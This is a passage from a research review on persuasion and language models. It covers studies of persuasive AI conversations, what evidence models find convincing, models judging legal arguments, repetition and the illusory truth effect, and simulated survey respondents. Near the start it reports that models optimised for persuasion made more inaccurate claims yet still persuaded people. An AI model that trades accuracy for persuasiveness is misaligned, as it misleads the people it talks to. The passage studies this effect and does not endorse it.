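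The extra claims were also less reliable. A model with access to web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Under the information strategy, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Training models to be more persuasive could also make their claims less accurate.

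False claims do not seem to be why these conversations persuaded people. A Llama model told to use fabricated information became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims. Still, people were persuaded despite the drop in accuracy, so an argument that persuades them better is not necessarily more truthful.

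### The same argument delivered differently

If information matters most, changing how a model delivers an argument should make little difference as long as the argument stays the same. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, provide some evidence for this. They had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. Some people in each group saw no persuasive message. The others received one of four treatments:

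- **Generic message.** A single message with strong arguments.
- **Tailored message.** A single message adapted to the person's traits and beliefs.
- **Direct conversation.** Six turns in which GPT-4 argued for the position.
- **Motivational interview.** Six turns in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

Argyle and colleagues predicted that the effects would increase in that order. They expected tailoring to make an argument more relevant, and conversation to draw people onto the central route by making them think harder. Instead, the treatments mostly moved attitudes by a similar amount, about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no clear effect on views about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so any advantage of tailoring or conversation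 was probably small.

The experiment does not test argument quality directly, because the researchers tried to keep the content constant. GPT-4o's summaries of the main argument in each message or conversation were similar across the four treatments. Argyle and colleagues suggest that content matters more than tailoring or interaction. Their results fit that idea, but proving it would require comparing strong and weak versions of the same argument.

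Like Argyle and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from tailoring, which added less than half a point on average. But they did find an advantage for conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The results may differ because Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations gave the models room to add facts, while Argyle and colleagues' conversations made much the same argument as the single messages. This is a guess, because the topics, countries and lengths of conversation also differed.

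### Expressed conviction

Confident language may also help persuade people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

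People chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's advantage was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14.

To find out what gave Claude its advantage, the researchers compared five features of the messages: length, positive or negative tone, hedges such as "maybe", intensifiers such as "deeply", and words of extreme certainty such as "completely" and "totally". When they analyzed all five together, only the words of extreme certainty helped explain Claude's 7.9-point advantage, accounting for about 1.4 points of it.

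This suggests that conviction persuades people, but the researchers did not vary these words experimentally. They counted them without considering context, and a persuader who writes "completely" may also argue better in other ways. DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up study, used such words even more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. Chen and colleagues found that definitive words on ChangeMyView were associated with slightly more success in persuading people and had no clear effect on models.

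Confidence can also lose its effect when people notice that a persuader is arguing for something false. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later chose its answers 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference.

Models may respond to confidence too. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated causal reasoning problems and stated how confident they were in their answers. Each was more likely to concede when its opponent was more confident. The paper notes that the more confident opponents may have had better arguments, so this result has the same weakness as the one for people.

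### Web pages that disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that whether a text addressed the question influenced models more than signs of the text's quality. They collected yes/no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to answer using only the information in them. The five models they tested, which included LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, are now obsolete.

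The researchers measured how convincing a passage was by its win rate:

win rate = times the model gives the passage's answer / times the model sees the passage with an opposing one

Suppose a passage says that aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers pair it with five passages that deny this. They show the model each pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever passage comes first or last. If the model answers "yes" in both orders against three of the opposing passages, in one order against the fourth and in neither against the fifth, the passage wins 7 of 10 comparisons, a win rate of 0.7. If an edit to the passage raises its win rate to 0.9, the edit has added 0.2.

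Wan and colleagues first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. Readability and variety of words made no difference. For every model except GPT-4, passages had higher win rates if they were closer in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate language-processing model. The exception might mean that a stronger model relied less on relevance, but the GPT-4 analysis used only 38 passages.

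They then edited the passages that supported "yes", mostly with Claude Instant, and measured the change in win rate. In some edits, they tried to make a passage more relevant to the question. In others, they changed its style or added details that earlier research had found to make websites more credible to people. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. The last column of the table gives the average length of the longest run of words that the edited passage shared with the question.

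| Edit | Aim | Words in common |
|---|---|---|
| State at the top that the text is about the question, and quote it | Relevance | 6.9 |
| Rewrite the text to focus on the question | Relevance | 5.1 |
| Add a sentence that makes the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.6 |
| Add sentences with keywords related to the question | Relevance | 2.5 |
| Add information about the general topic | Style | 2.5 |
| Add an author's name and phone number | Style | 2.4 |
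| Add scientific references | Style | 2.4 |
| Make the text sound more confident | Style | 2.2 |
| Make the text sound more objective | Style | 2.2 |
| Use more technical language | Style | 2.0 |

The edits for relevance raised win rates substantially compared with the control, while the edits for style had little effect or lowered them. Simply stating that the text was about the question made it more convincing, but adding scientific references or using a neutral tone did not.

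Several of the edits are poor tests of what their names suggest. The instruction to add information specified sentences with no bearing on the answer, so its failure does not contradict the finding that people respond to additional facts. In the political conversations, those facts supported the model's case. The instruction to add references included no studies for Claude Instant to cite, so the references may have been vague or invented. Adding a sentence that makes the answer obvious changes the passage's claims as well as its relevance.

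The comparison with people is also indirect, because Wan and colleagues relied on earlier studies of how people judge the credibility of websites and did not show these pairs of passages to people. A reader might trust a page more because it has references and still base their answer on another page that addresses the question more plainly.

### Ratings that did not predict answers

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate passages from one to five. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, and the researchers concluded that models can't put into words how convincing a passage is.

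A simpler explanation is that the rating and the win rate measured different things. The rating prompt asked how credible the source was but left out the question the passage was supposed to answer. A model shown only a passage about sweeteners could not judge how well the passage answered a question about cancer, and relevance had the most influence on the answers. The researchers had also removed web addresses and publication dates, which left the model with little information about the source.

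A passage's win rate also depends on how convincing the opposing passages are, and a model that rates the passage alone can't see them. The rating prompt also included examples of high and low ratings from a collection of human credibility judgements, which may have pushed the models towards human standards that they did not apply when answering. To test whether models can report what convinces them, researchers would have to show them the question and both passages, then ask which passage is more convincing.

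Later studies did find gaps between how models rate evidence and how they use it. Schuster and colleagues report that the source preferences models give when asked directly differ significantly from those their answers reflect when two sources conflict. The poor match between ratings and answers may therefore be partly real, even though the 2024 experiment exaggerates it.

### Evidence quality in newer models

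A test of 13 models from October 2026 shows how a model can recognise good evidence without using it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave the models short scenarios in which two sources disagree. They changed one feature at a time and measured how often the models changed sides:

- **Track record.** The two sources swap histories, so the one whose earlier reports had usually been right becomes the one whose reports had usually been wrong.
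- **Evidence quality.** A record either identifies its subject fully or leaves out part of the identifier. For example, a photograph might show all or only part of a crate's number.
- **Independence.** Two reports come either from separate observations or from the same one.
- **Order.** The same information appears in a different order.

The table shows the change in the models' choices in percentage points. For order, it shows the size of the change regardless of direction.

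| Model | Track record | Evidence quality | Independence | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

When asked directly, all six models identified the source with the better track record at least 98.8% of the time. GPT-6 Sol followed that source in every case, but Qwen3.8-27B ignored the difference. Evidence quality had a small effect on all the models, at most about 15 points. That may be reasonable, since a record with part of an identifier missing can still be useful. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have given evidence quality more weight.

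Zhang and colleagues then gave some of the Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence. In two 27-billion-parameter models, this increased the effect of the track record by 39 and 47 points compared with presenting the same facts as a structured list. These models could use the information but did not do so by default.

Unlike the 2024 experiment, this one made no changes that affected how relevant a text was to the question. It still shows that the broad conclusion from 2024, that signs of reliability have little effect on models, is false for several current models. It also shows that generalising from one model to another is risky.

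Models can also tell better reasoning from worse to some extent. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a user disputes a model's answer and proposes another. Models were less likely to switch if their original answer was right, and the rebuttals that persuaded them contained better reasoning on average. The paper measures the benefit of each kind of rebuttal by its correction rate:

correction rate = share of wrong answers the model gives up − share of right answers it gives up

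Rebuttals with full reasoning had a higher correction rate than those with partial reasoning or only an answer. But the most persuasive kind of rebuttal had one of the lowest correction rates, 17.1 points. In the political conversations too, what persuaded most often did not lead to the most accurate beliefs.

### Models as judges of legal arguments

Legal disputes are a demanding test of argument quality because both sides usually have a reasonable case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty other combinations of model and reasoning setting acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written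 by different advocates, then decided who should win.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate that wins more than half of its cases must be arguing better by the judge's standards. They measured how easily a judge was persuaded by how far the advocates' win rates departed from 50%:

persuadability = |wins by advocate A − wins by advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

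If advocate A wins 75 of 100 trials and advocate B wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. Judges' average persuadability across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Even the lowest scores were statistically significant, so every judge was persuadable to some extent. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the better advocate won 63% to 91% of trials.

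Legal content seems to explain part of this advantage. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups. The margins were small, with win rates from 51% to 68%, and only one was statistically significant by itself. The eight results are also not independent, because different judges assessed the same arguments.

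A second clue is that judges usually distinguished more sharply between advocates in American cases than in Irish ones. The researchers think models know more American law and so can better recognise a strong argument about it. With only five cases from each of the three legal systems, the difference could also be due to the cases themselves.

The number of arguments had no consistent effect. The table gives results for six of the judges. The second column covers cases where one side made more separate arguments than the other. The last column shows how often a judge changed its original decision after reading only an argument for the opposite side.

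| Judge | Side with more arguments won | Result changed when the order was reversed | Changed its decision after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano | 53% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 26% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 31% | 72% |

(The last two columns for Gemini use version 3.1. Gemini, Claude and the Qwen models had higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.1 had a medium setting and GPT-5 nano a minimal one.)

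Only the Gemini and Qwen results in the second column differ clearly from 50%. Gemini favoured the side that made fewer arguments, while the Qwen models favoured the side that made more. These mixed results contrast with the political conversations, where people generally responded to additional claims. The comparison is loose, however, because one legal argument can contain many factual claims.

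Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of a law also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But advocates may turn to a law's purpose when its wording is against them, just as persuaders in the donation dialogues may have turned to guilt when they were failing.

The order of the arguments influenced every judge, even though it has no legal significance. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that answer questions from several retrieved documents, although larger models gave steadier answers. In the legal study, GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in more than half of the cases when the order changed. It also scored among the lowest on persuadability, probably because it could not tell which of two competing arguments was stronger. It was not generally hard to persuade, since most one-sided arguments swayed it.

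To compare the model judges with people, Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and choose the more persuasive one in each. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the models consistently did. The models may therefore respond to something that the graduates did not value, but the graduates are an unreliable standard because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.12.

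### Why relevance counts for so much

Wan and colleagues interpret their results as a failure of judgement, with models relying too much on relevance and overlooking the qualities that people look for in evidence. But models may favour relevance because it is useful in the tasks they usually perform. A system that answers questions from search results often retrieves pages that are on the wrong subject or that mention the subject without answering the question, so a model that prefers the passage closest to the question will often do well.

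On this view, ignoring the style edits could be sensible. A model that has to answer from two passages alone can't look up a reference, and a more neutral tone adds no evidence. References and tone are not necessarily a good standard for models just because people may use them as shortcuts when they judge a website.

Favoring text that appears relevant helps with search results in general, but that does not fully justify the models' behavior here. Wan and colleagues had already discarded passages that were not closely related to the question, so both passages in each pair were relevant. Adding a statement that the text is about the question therefore gave the model almost no new information, yet it still raised the win rate. Anyone who writes a web page could exploit this weakness.

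Newer experiments suggest that models give argument quality at least some weight. Models judging legal cases gave some weight to content, better-reasoned rebuttals persuaded models more often, and several models relied heavily on a source's track record. But a preference for relevance can't explain why the order of two legal arguments changes a verdict, or why a model identifies the more reliable source and then disregards it.

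Comparing a model before and after training on retrieval tasks would show whether such training creates the preference for relevance, but none of these studies did this. A version of the Missouri experiment would help settle the remaining questions. Researchers could write strong and weak arguments for the same answer, matched for length and relevance to the question, and show them to both people and models. They would first need to check that people can tell the strong arguments from the weak ones, because law graduates often disagree about which argument is stronger.

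## Repetition

People tend to judge a statement truer when they see it a second time, even though repetition gives no new reason to believe it. Some language models do the same, but in others repetition raises ratings of every kind or leaves judgements of truth unchanged. The earlier text is also still in a model's input, while people rely on memory, so similar results may have different causes.

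### The illusory truth effect in people

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements, on subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, was true or false. There were three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. People became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while average ratings of the other statements did not change.

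*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) reports two measures of this effect across 51 studies. Ratings of the same statement rose by an average of 0.39 standard deviations from the first encounter to the second. Repeated statements were rated about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones, on average.

A newer meta-analysis by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, covers 182 studies and 31,184 people. The effect was 0.37 after a correction for small studies, which tended to report larger effects. With an effect of that size, a repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

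The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process information. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues support this explanation by citing research in which the effect reversed after people learned to associate fluency with falsehood. Another theory, compatible with the first, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions.

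Knowing the relevant facts does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition, and neither does a reward for accuracy. The task people do when they first encounter a statement matters much more. The effect was 0.42 when that task was unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting the statement was, but only 0.10 when they judged whether it was true.

When repetition raises a statement's truth ratings, the cause may be a specific effect on perceived truth or the mere exposure effect, people's general tendency to like things more once they are familiar. If the repeated statement also seems more important, interesting and cheerful, general familiarity could explain all four changes. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to collect ratings of qualities besides truth.

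### The same test for people and GPT-3

Griffin and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "Orchids grow wild in every continent". Each participant rated 32 of them on a six-point scale for one of four attributes: truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). Everyone then rated a second set of 32, half of which came from the first. The experiment included every combination of first and second attribute, so some participants rated interest and then truth, while others rated truth both times.

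The table shows how much an earlier rating on a different attribute changed the later rating, for a statement in the middle of the scale.

| Later rating | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Only the two changes in truth ratings were statistically significant. Mere exposure therefore does not explain the result for people or GPT-3. When either rated the same attribute twice, none of the ratings changed significantly.

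Repetition raised GPT-3's truth ratings about twice as much as people's, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.22 to 0.95 for GPT-3 and 0.12 to 0.39 for people), so the true effects could be similar.

Repetition affects GPT-3's truth ratings much as it affects people's, but the ratings themselves can differ. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0, or "definitely true". A model's ratings can therefore still be a poor guide to which statements people believe.

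### Five simulated news feeds

The result for GPT-3 does not hold for newer models in general. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four models with the same 100 statements, this time as social media posts. They told each model to act as a user of X and showed it five feeds of four posts. The model could reshare each post, comment on it or do nothing. One post appeared in all five feeds and the other 15 appeared once each.

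The model then rated four statements, the repeated post and three new ones, on a seven-point scale for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The researchers made ten sets of feeds for each statement and ran each set three times, which gave 336,000 ratings. The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus the average rating of new ones.

| Rating | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
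|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.26 | −0.11 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret these results as four different patterns. Gemma shows an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen shows a mere exposure effect because all its ratings rose, with importance rising the most. GPT-5-nano shows no effect on truth, and it rated repeated posts as slightly less interesting. Llama fits neither effect because its truth ratings rose a little while its other ratings fell.

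The smallest differences are less certain than their significance tests indicate. The researchers report that the models gave practically identical ratings when rerun on the same feeds. The three runs therefore contain little more information than one, but the main analysis counts all three.

The models were also small. Three have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is a small version of GPT-5. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because they are fast enough for simulations with many users. Their results are relevant to such simulations but may not apply to the strongest current models.

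### How the effect depends on the starting rating

A single average hides the fact that repetition affects some statements much more than others. Bouleimen and colleagues describe this with an equation adapted from the earlier study:

r' = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

Here, r is a statement's average rating when new, r' is its average rating after repetition, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the change in rating for a statement that starts at 4. The tilt is how much that change grows or shrinks for each point above 4. If the tilt is negative, repetition raises low ratings more than high ones.

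For truth ratings, Gemma's offset is 0.868 and its tilt is −0.365. (These and the following estimates are for the higher of two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The setting made little difference.) A statement that starts at 2, "probably false", and one that starts at 6, "probably true", change as follows:

r' = 2 + 0.868 + (2 − 4) × (−0.365) = 2 + 0.868 + 0.730 = 3.60

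r' = 6 + 0.868 + (6 − 4) × (−0.365) = 6 + 0.868 − 0.730 = 6.14

Repetition moves the first statement most of the way to "uncertain" and hardly changes the second. The next table shows the same calculation for all four models.

| Model | Offset | Tilt | Starts at 2 | Starts at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.868 | −0.365 | 3.60 | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.910 | −0.225 | 3.36 | 6.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.258 | −0.149 | 2.56 | 5.96 |
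| GPT-5-nano | −0.063 | 0.001 | 1.94 | 5.94 |

Neither of GPT-5-nano's estimates differs significantly from zero. The other models' estimates were similar when the researchers left out statements that started above 6, so the limited room for high ratings to rise does not explain the negative tilts.

A straight line may still describe extreme cases poorly. It predicts the largest increase for the least plausible statements, but Ye and colleagues report that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer to people.

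The offsets also make the classification of Gemma less certain. Its offset is 0.882 for importance and 0.868 for truth, so repeating a statement that starts in the middle of both scales raises its importance rating about as much as its truth rating. Gemma's average increase was larger for truth partly because the two kinds of rating started from different levels and had different tilts. The evidence that repetition has a special effect on truth ratings in Gemma is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

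Judged by offset and tilt, Llama resembles people more closely than Gemma does, although Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may approximate people most realistically in simulations of misinformation. In the earlier experiment, people's truth ratings had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, almost exactly the same as Llama's. People's other ratings did not change significantly, and of Llama's other offsets, only the one for sentiment was significant (−0.23).

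That comparison is approximate because the people rated statements on a six-point scale after seeing each one once, while the models used a seven-point scale after being shown each one five times. Neither study compared one earlier exposure with several, so the studies show the effect of having seen a statement before but not the effect of each further repetition.

### Whether people and models share a cause

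The fluency explanation assumes that people have been changed by something they encountered earlier and can no longer see. The gap between first exposure and test was short in the GPT-3 experiment, which took people about ten minutes. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, about three quarters of the results come from tests on the same day as the first exposure, but the effect was still 0.25 in studies with a gap of more than a week.

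A model has no such gap. GPT-3 kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so Griffin and colleagues began the second prompt with the full statements and the model's earlier ratings of them. In the news-feed experiment, all five feeds were still in the context window when the model gave its ratings, so it could in principle count how often a post had appeared.

This difference could matter even where the results agree. Repeating a statement did not make people or GPT-3 rate it truer if they had already rated its truth. For people, Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, and that this stops preventing the repetition effect after about two days. GPT-3 could simply have copied its earlier answer from the prompt, which would prevent the effect for as long as the answer stayed there.

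Copying is a plausible cause of some repetition effects in models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested the Pythia family of models with prompts that contradicted what they had learned about capital cities. When the false statement appeared twice just before the question, models of every size gave the false answer 85% to 97% of the time, and more copies made little difference.

In another test, the researchers changed the statement to say that the city was *not* the capital. This hardly affected the smallest model, which often gave the city's name anyway, but it made the largest model 42 percentage points less likely to do so. The smallest model seems to have copied the name largely regardless of what the sentence meant.

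Copying a word cannot directly explain the news-feed results, because the models had to answer with a number that was not in the posts. They may have treated a post's presence in every feed as evidence that many people believed it, which would be a form of social proof. Consistency with their own behaviour is another possible explanation, since having reshared a post might lead a model to rate it more highly, much as an earlier agreement makes further agreement more likely. In an example conversation from Bouleimen and colleagues, the model ignores a post about women with unusual colour vision three times, reshares it twice and then rates it "possibly true".

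Something like fluency could also raise a model's truth ratings. Language models predict text, and a sentence already in the context is easier to predict. If that ease raised the ratings, models and people would share a similar mechanism as well as similar results. Researchers could test this by checking whether the statements that become most predictable also gain the most in rated truth, but neither study did so. They could also let people reread the feeds while rating the posts, to see whether the human effect persists when people don't have to rely on memory.

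### Repeated sources in a prompt

Repetition can influence models more than the source does. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, models usually preferred a table from a government body to a conflicting one from a social media user. The researchers then tried three ways of adding support for the social media version:

- **The same user twice.** Showing the user's table a second time shifted the models' preferences by 30 percentage points on average.
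- **Two users, two tables.** Attributing the identical tables to different users shifted preferences by 34 points.
- **Two users, one table.** Naming both users above a single table shifted preferences by only 6 points.

All 13 models preferred the social media version when its table appeared twice, and all kept their preference for the government when the social media table appeared once. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than the number of people behind it. In social proof experiments that repeat an answer once for each member of a group, part of the apparent conformity may be a response to the repeated text.

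Using invented facts probably made the models easier to sway. Telling models to assess the sources and not let simple repetition influence them weakened the effect, but most models did not return to their original preferences. Further training worked better. In one small Gemma model, training combined with an instruction to consider the sources reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect and cite evidence that repetition can outweigh a source's credibility for people too. But people can also use the source to resist repetition. Ye and colleagues reviewed studies in which some participants had a cue that a source was unreliable, such as being told that everything one speaker said was false. On average, these participants judged repeated statements less true than new ones. Such a warning is much clearer than a social media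 username, so this finding does not show that people would have resisted the repeated tables.

### Restating an argument

Restating an argument repeats its reasons as well as its claim. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* tested this kind of repetition with yes/no questions and web documents that opposed a model's initial answer. The model received up to ten documents, either from different sources or paraphrased from a single document. The table shows how often it changed its answer.

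| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than independent documents did in all four models, although independent documents should normally provide more evidence. This advantage emerged as the number of documents grew. With one or two documents, different sources worked better on Llama, and all the models that changed their answers needed fewer documents on average when the sources differed.

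The paper interprets this as an illusory truth effect, but the two sets of documents differed in more than repetition. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the argument clearer. The web documents also varied in quality, and the dataset labels about three quarters of them weak. A fairer test would use equally clear documents of similar strength in both sets.

Paraphrases changed models' answers less often when the prompt already contained one document for each side. In that setting, Llama responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. A persuader that only restates its claim may therefore do well when the model has been given only one side, but less well in a debate.

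Restating an argument can work on people too. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for paraphrases, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 results involved paraphrases. The experiments also mostly used short statements, so they provide little evidence on whether a person would find five versions of one argument more convincing than five separate arguments.

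### Repetition in training data

A claim that appears often in training data can change a model's parameters, so its influence can last from one conversation to the next. Griffin and colleagues considered imitating people's first exposure to the statements by training GPT-3 further on them before asking for ratings. They decided against it because it seemed more like learning facts at school than reading a statement shortly before judging it.

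*Layer of Truth* (2025) examines how repeated false statements affect models during further training on new text. It notes that false claims can do harm without outnumbering true ones if they appear often enough to pull the model away from what it had learned. It compares this to the illusory truth effect in people but does not assume that the psychological process is the same.

Factors other than frequency also matter in training. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines why models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. The researchers trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would favour the correct solution half the time.

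One plausible reason for doing better is that correct solutions follow shared rules, which are easier to learn than unrelated mistakes. That would protect less against false claims about isolated facts, such as the number of arches in an aqueduct, because no general rule distinguishes the right number from a wrong one.

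## Whether models rate persuasiveness as people do

A health agency choosing between two flu leaflets could use a language model in three ways. It could ask the model how a particular person will respond to each leaflet, ask which leaflet will persuade more people on average, or have the model play a reader and see whether the model's own answer changes. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

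Suppose that 60 of 100 readers find a leaflet with a patient's story more persuasive, and 40 prefer one with a doctor's advice. A model that always picks the story identifies the more persuasive leaflet overall but is wrong about 40 readers. When the same model plays a reader, it may change its answer only after reading the doctor's advice. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that models' ratings of web pages had little relation to which pages determined the models' answers.

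### A simulated reader for each participant

Pohl and colleagues tested how well models predict individuals' responses. Their 391 participants were representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. On each of three topics, participants rated a statement such as "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", or its opposite, before and after reading three Reddit comments. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Each topic had three sets of comments (mostly in favour, mostly against and fairly neutral), and each participant saw one set at random.

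Six models then simulated every participant on every topic, which gave 1,173 comparisons per model. Each model received the participant's starting stance, personal details and familiarity with the topic. In the table, the error is the average distance between real and simulated final stances on the five-point scale. The difference is the average human stance minus the average simulated one, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Kendall's tau measures how closely the human and simulated rankings of the comments agree.

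| Model | Error | Difference | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 | 0.12 | −0.04 |

After a correction for testing six models, only Llama's average differed significantly from people's. But a researcher who chose a model by its average alone would have picked GPT-5-Mini, one of the worst models for simulating individuals.

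Some error is unavoidable, and a realistic simulation can have more error than an unrealistic one. Suppose ten people start at "agree", seven stay there and three drop by two points. A model that predicts no change for anyone has an average error of 0.6 points. A model that correctly predicts that three people will drop, but picks the three at random, has an average error of about 0.84 points, even though it represents the group more accurately.

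For all six models in the study, the distribution of final stances also differed significantly from the human one, generally with too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. People shifted less often but further, and the size of their shifts varied more (standard deviation 0.87) than any model's.

Some models also reacted to wording that made no detectable difference to how much people changed their views. Gemini's simulated readers lowered their support by an average of 0.54 points when the statement was in favour of a basic income, but by only 0.05 when it was against. Real participants lowered theirs by similar amounts with both wordings (0.43 and 0.36).

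Larger models usually had smaller errors. In a further test of two model families, the largest model without a mixture-of-experts design (which uses only part of the model at a time) had the lowest error in each family, at 0.69 for Gemma-4 and 0.78 for Qwen3.5. But size did not reliably remove bias in the averages, and the lightweight Gemini model did better than GPT-5.2. Pohl and colleagues also compared OLMo 3 at different stages of post-training and found no general improvement or decline.

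### The need for real starting beliefs

All these results depend on the models being given each participant's real starting stance. When the models had to generate it themselves, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their final stances differed systematically from people's (p < 0.0001).

The demographic and personality details were of little use even when the models had the real starting stance. Pohl and colleagues removed these details for three models and found no consistent change in accuracy. GPT-5-Mini's average difference from people went from 0.011 to −0.005, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.055 to 0.073. The details were also poor predictors of which people would change their minds, so a perfect simulation might not have gained much from them.

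Other recent studies found the same problem with invented beliefs. Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which "digital twins", models that imitate particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views. Pohl and colleagues found too much neutrality rather than too much uniformity within groups, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the task.

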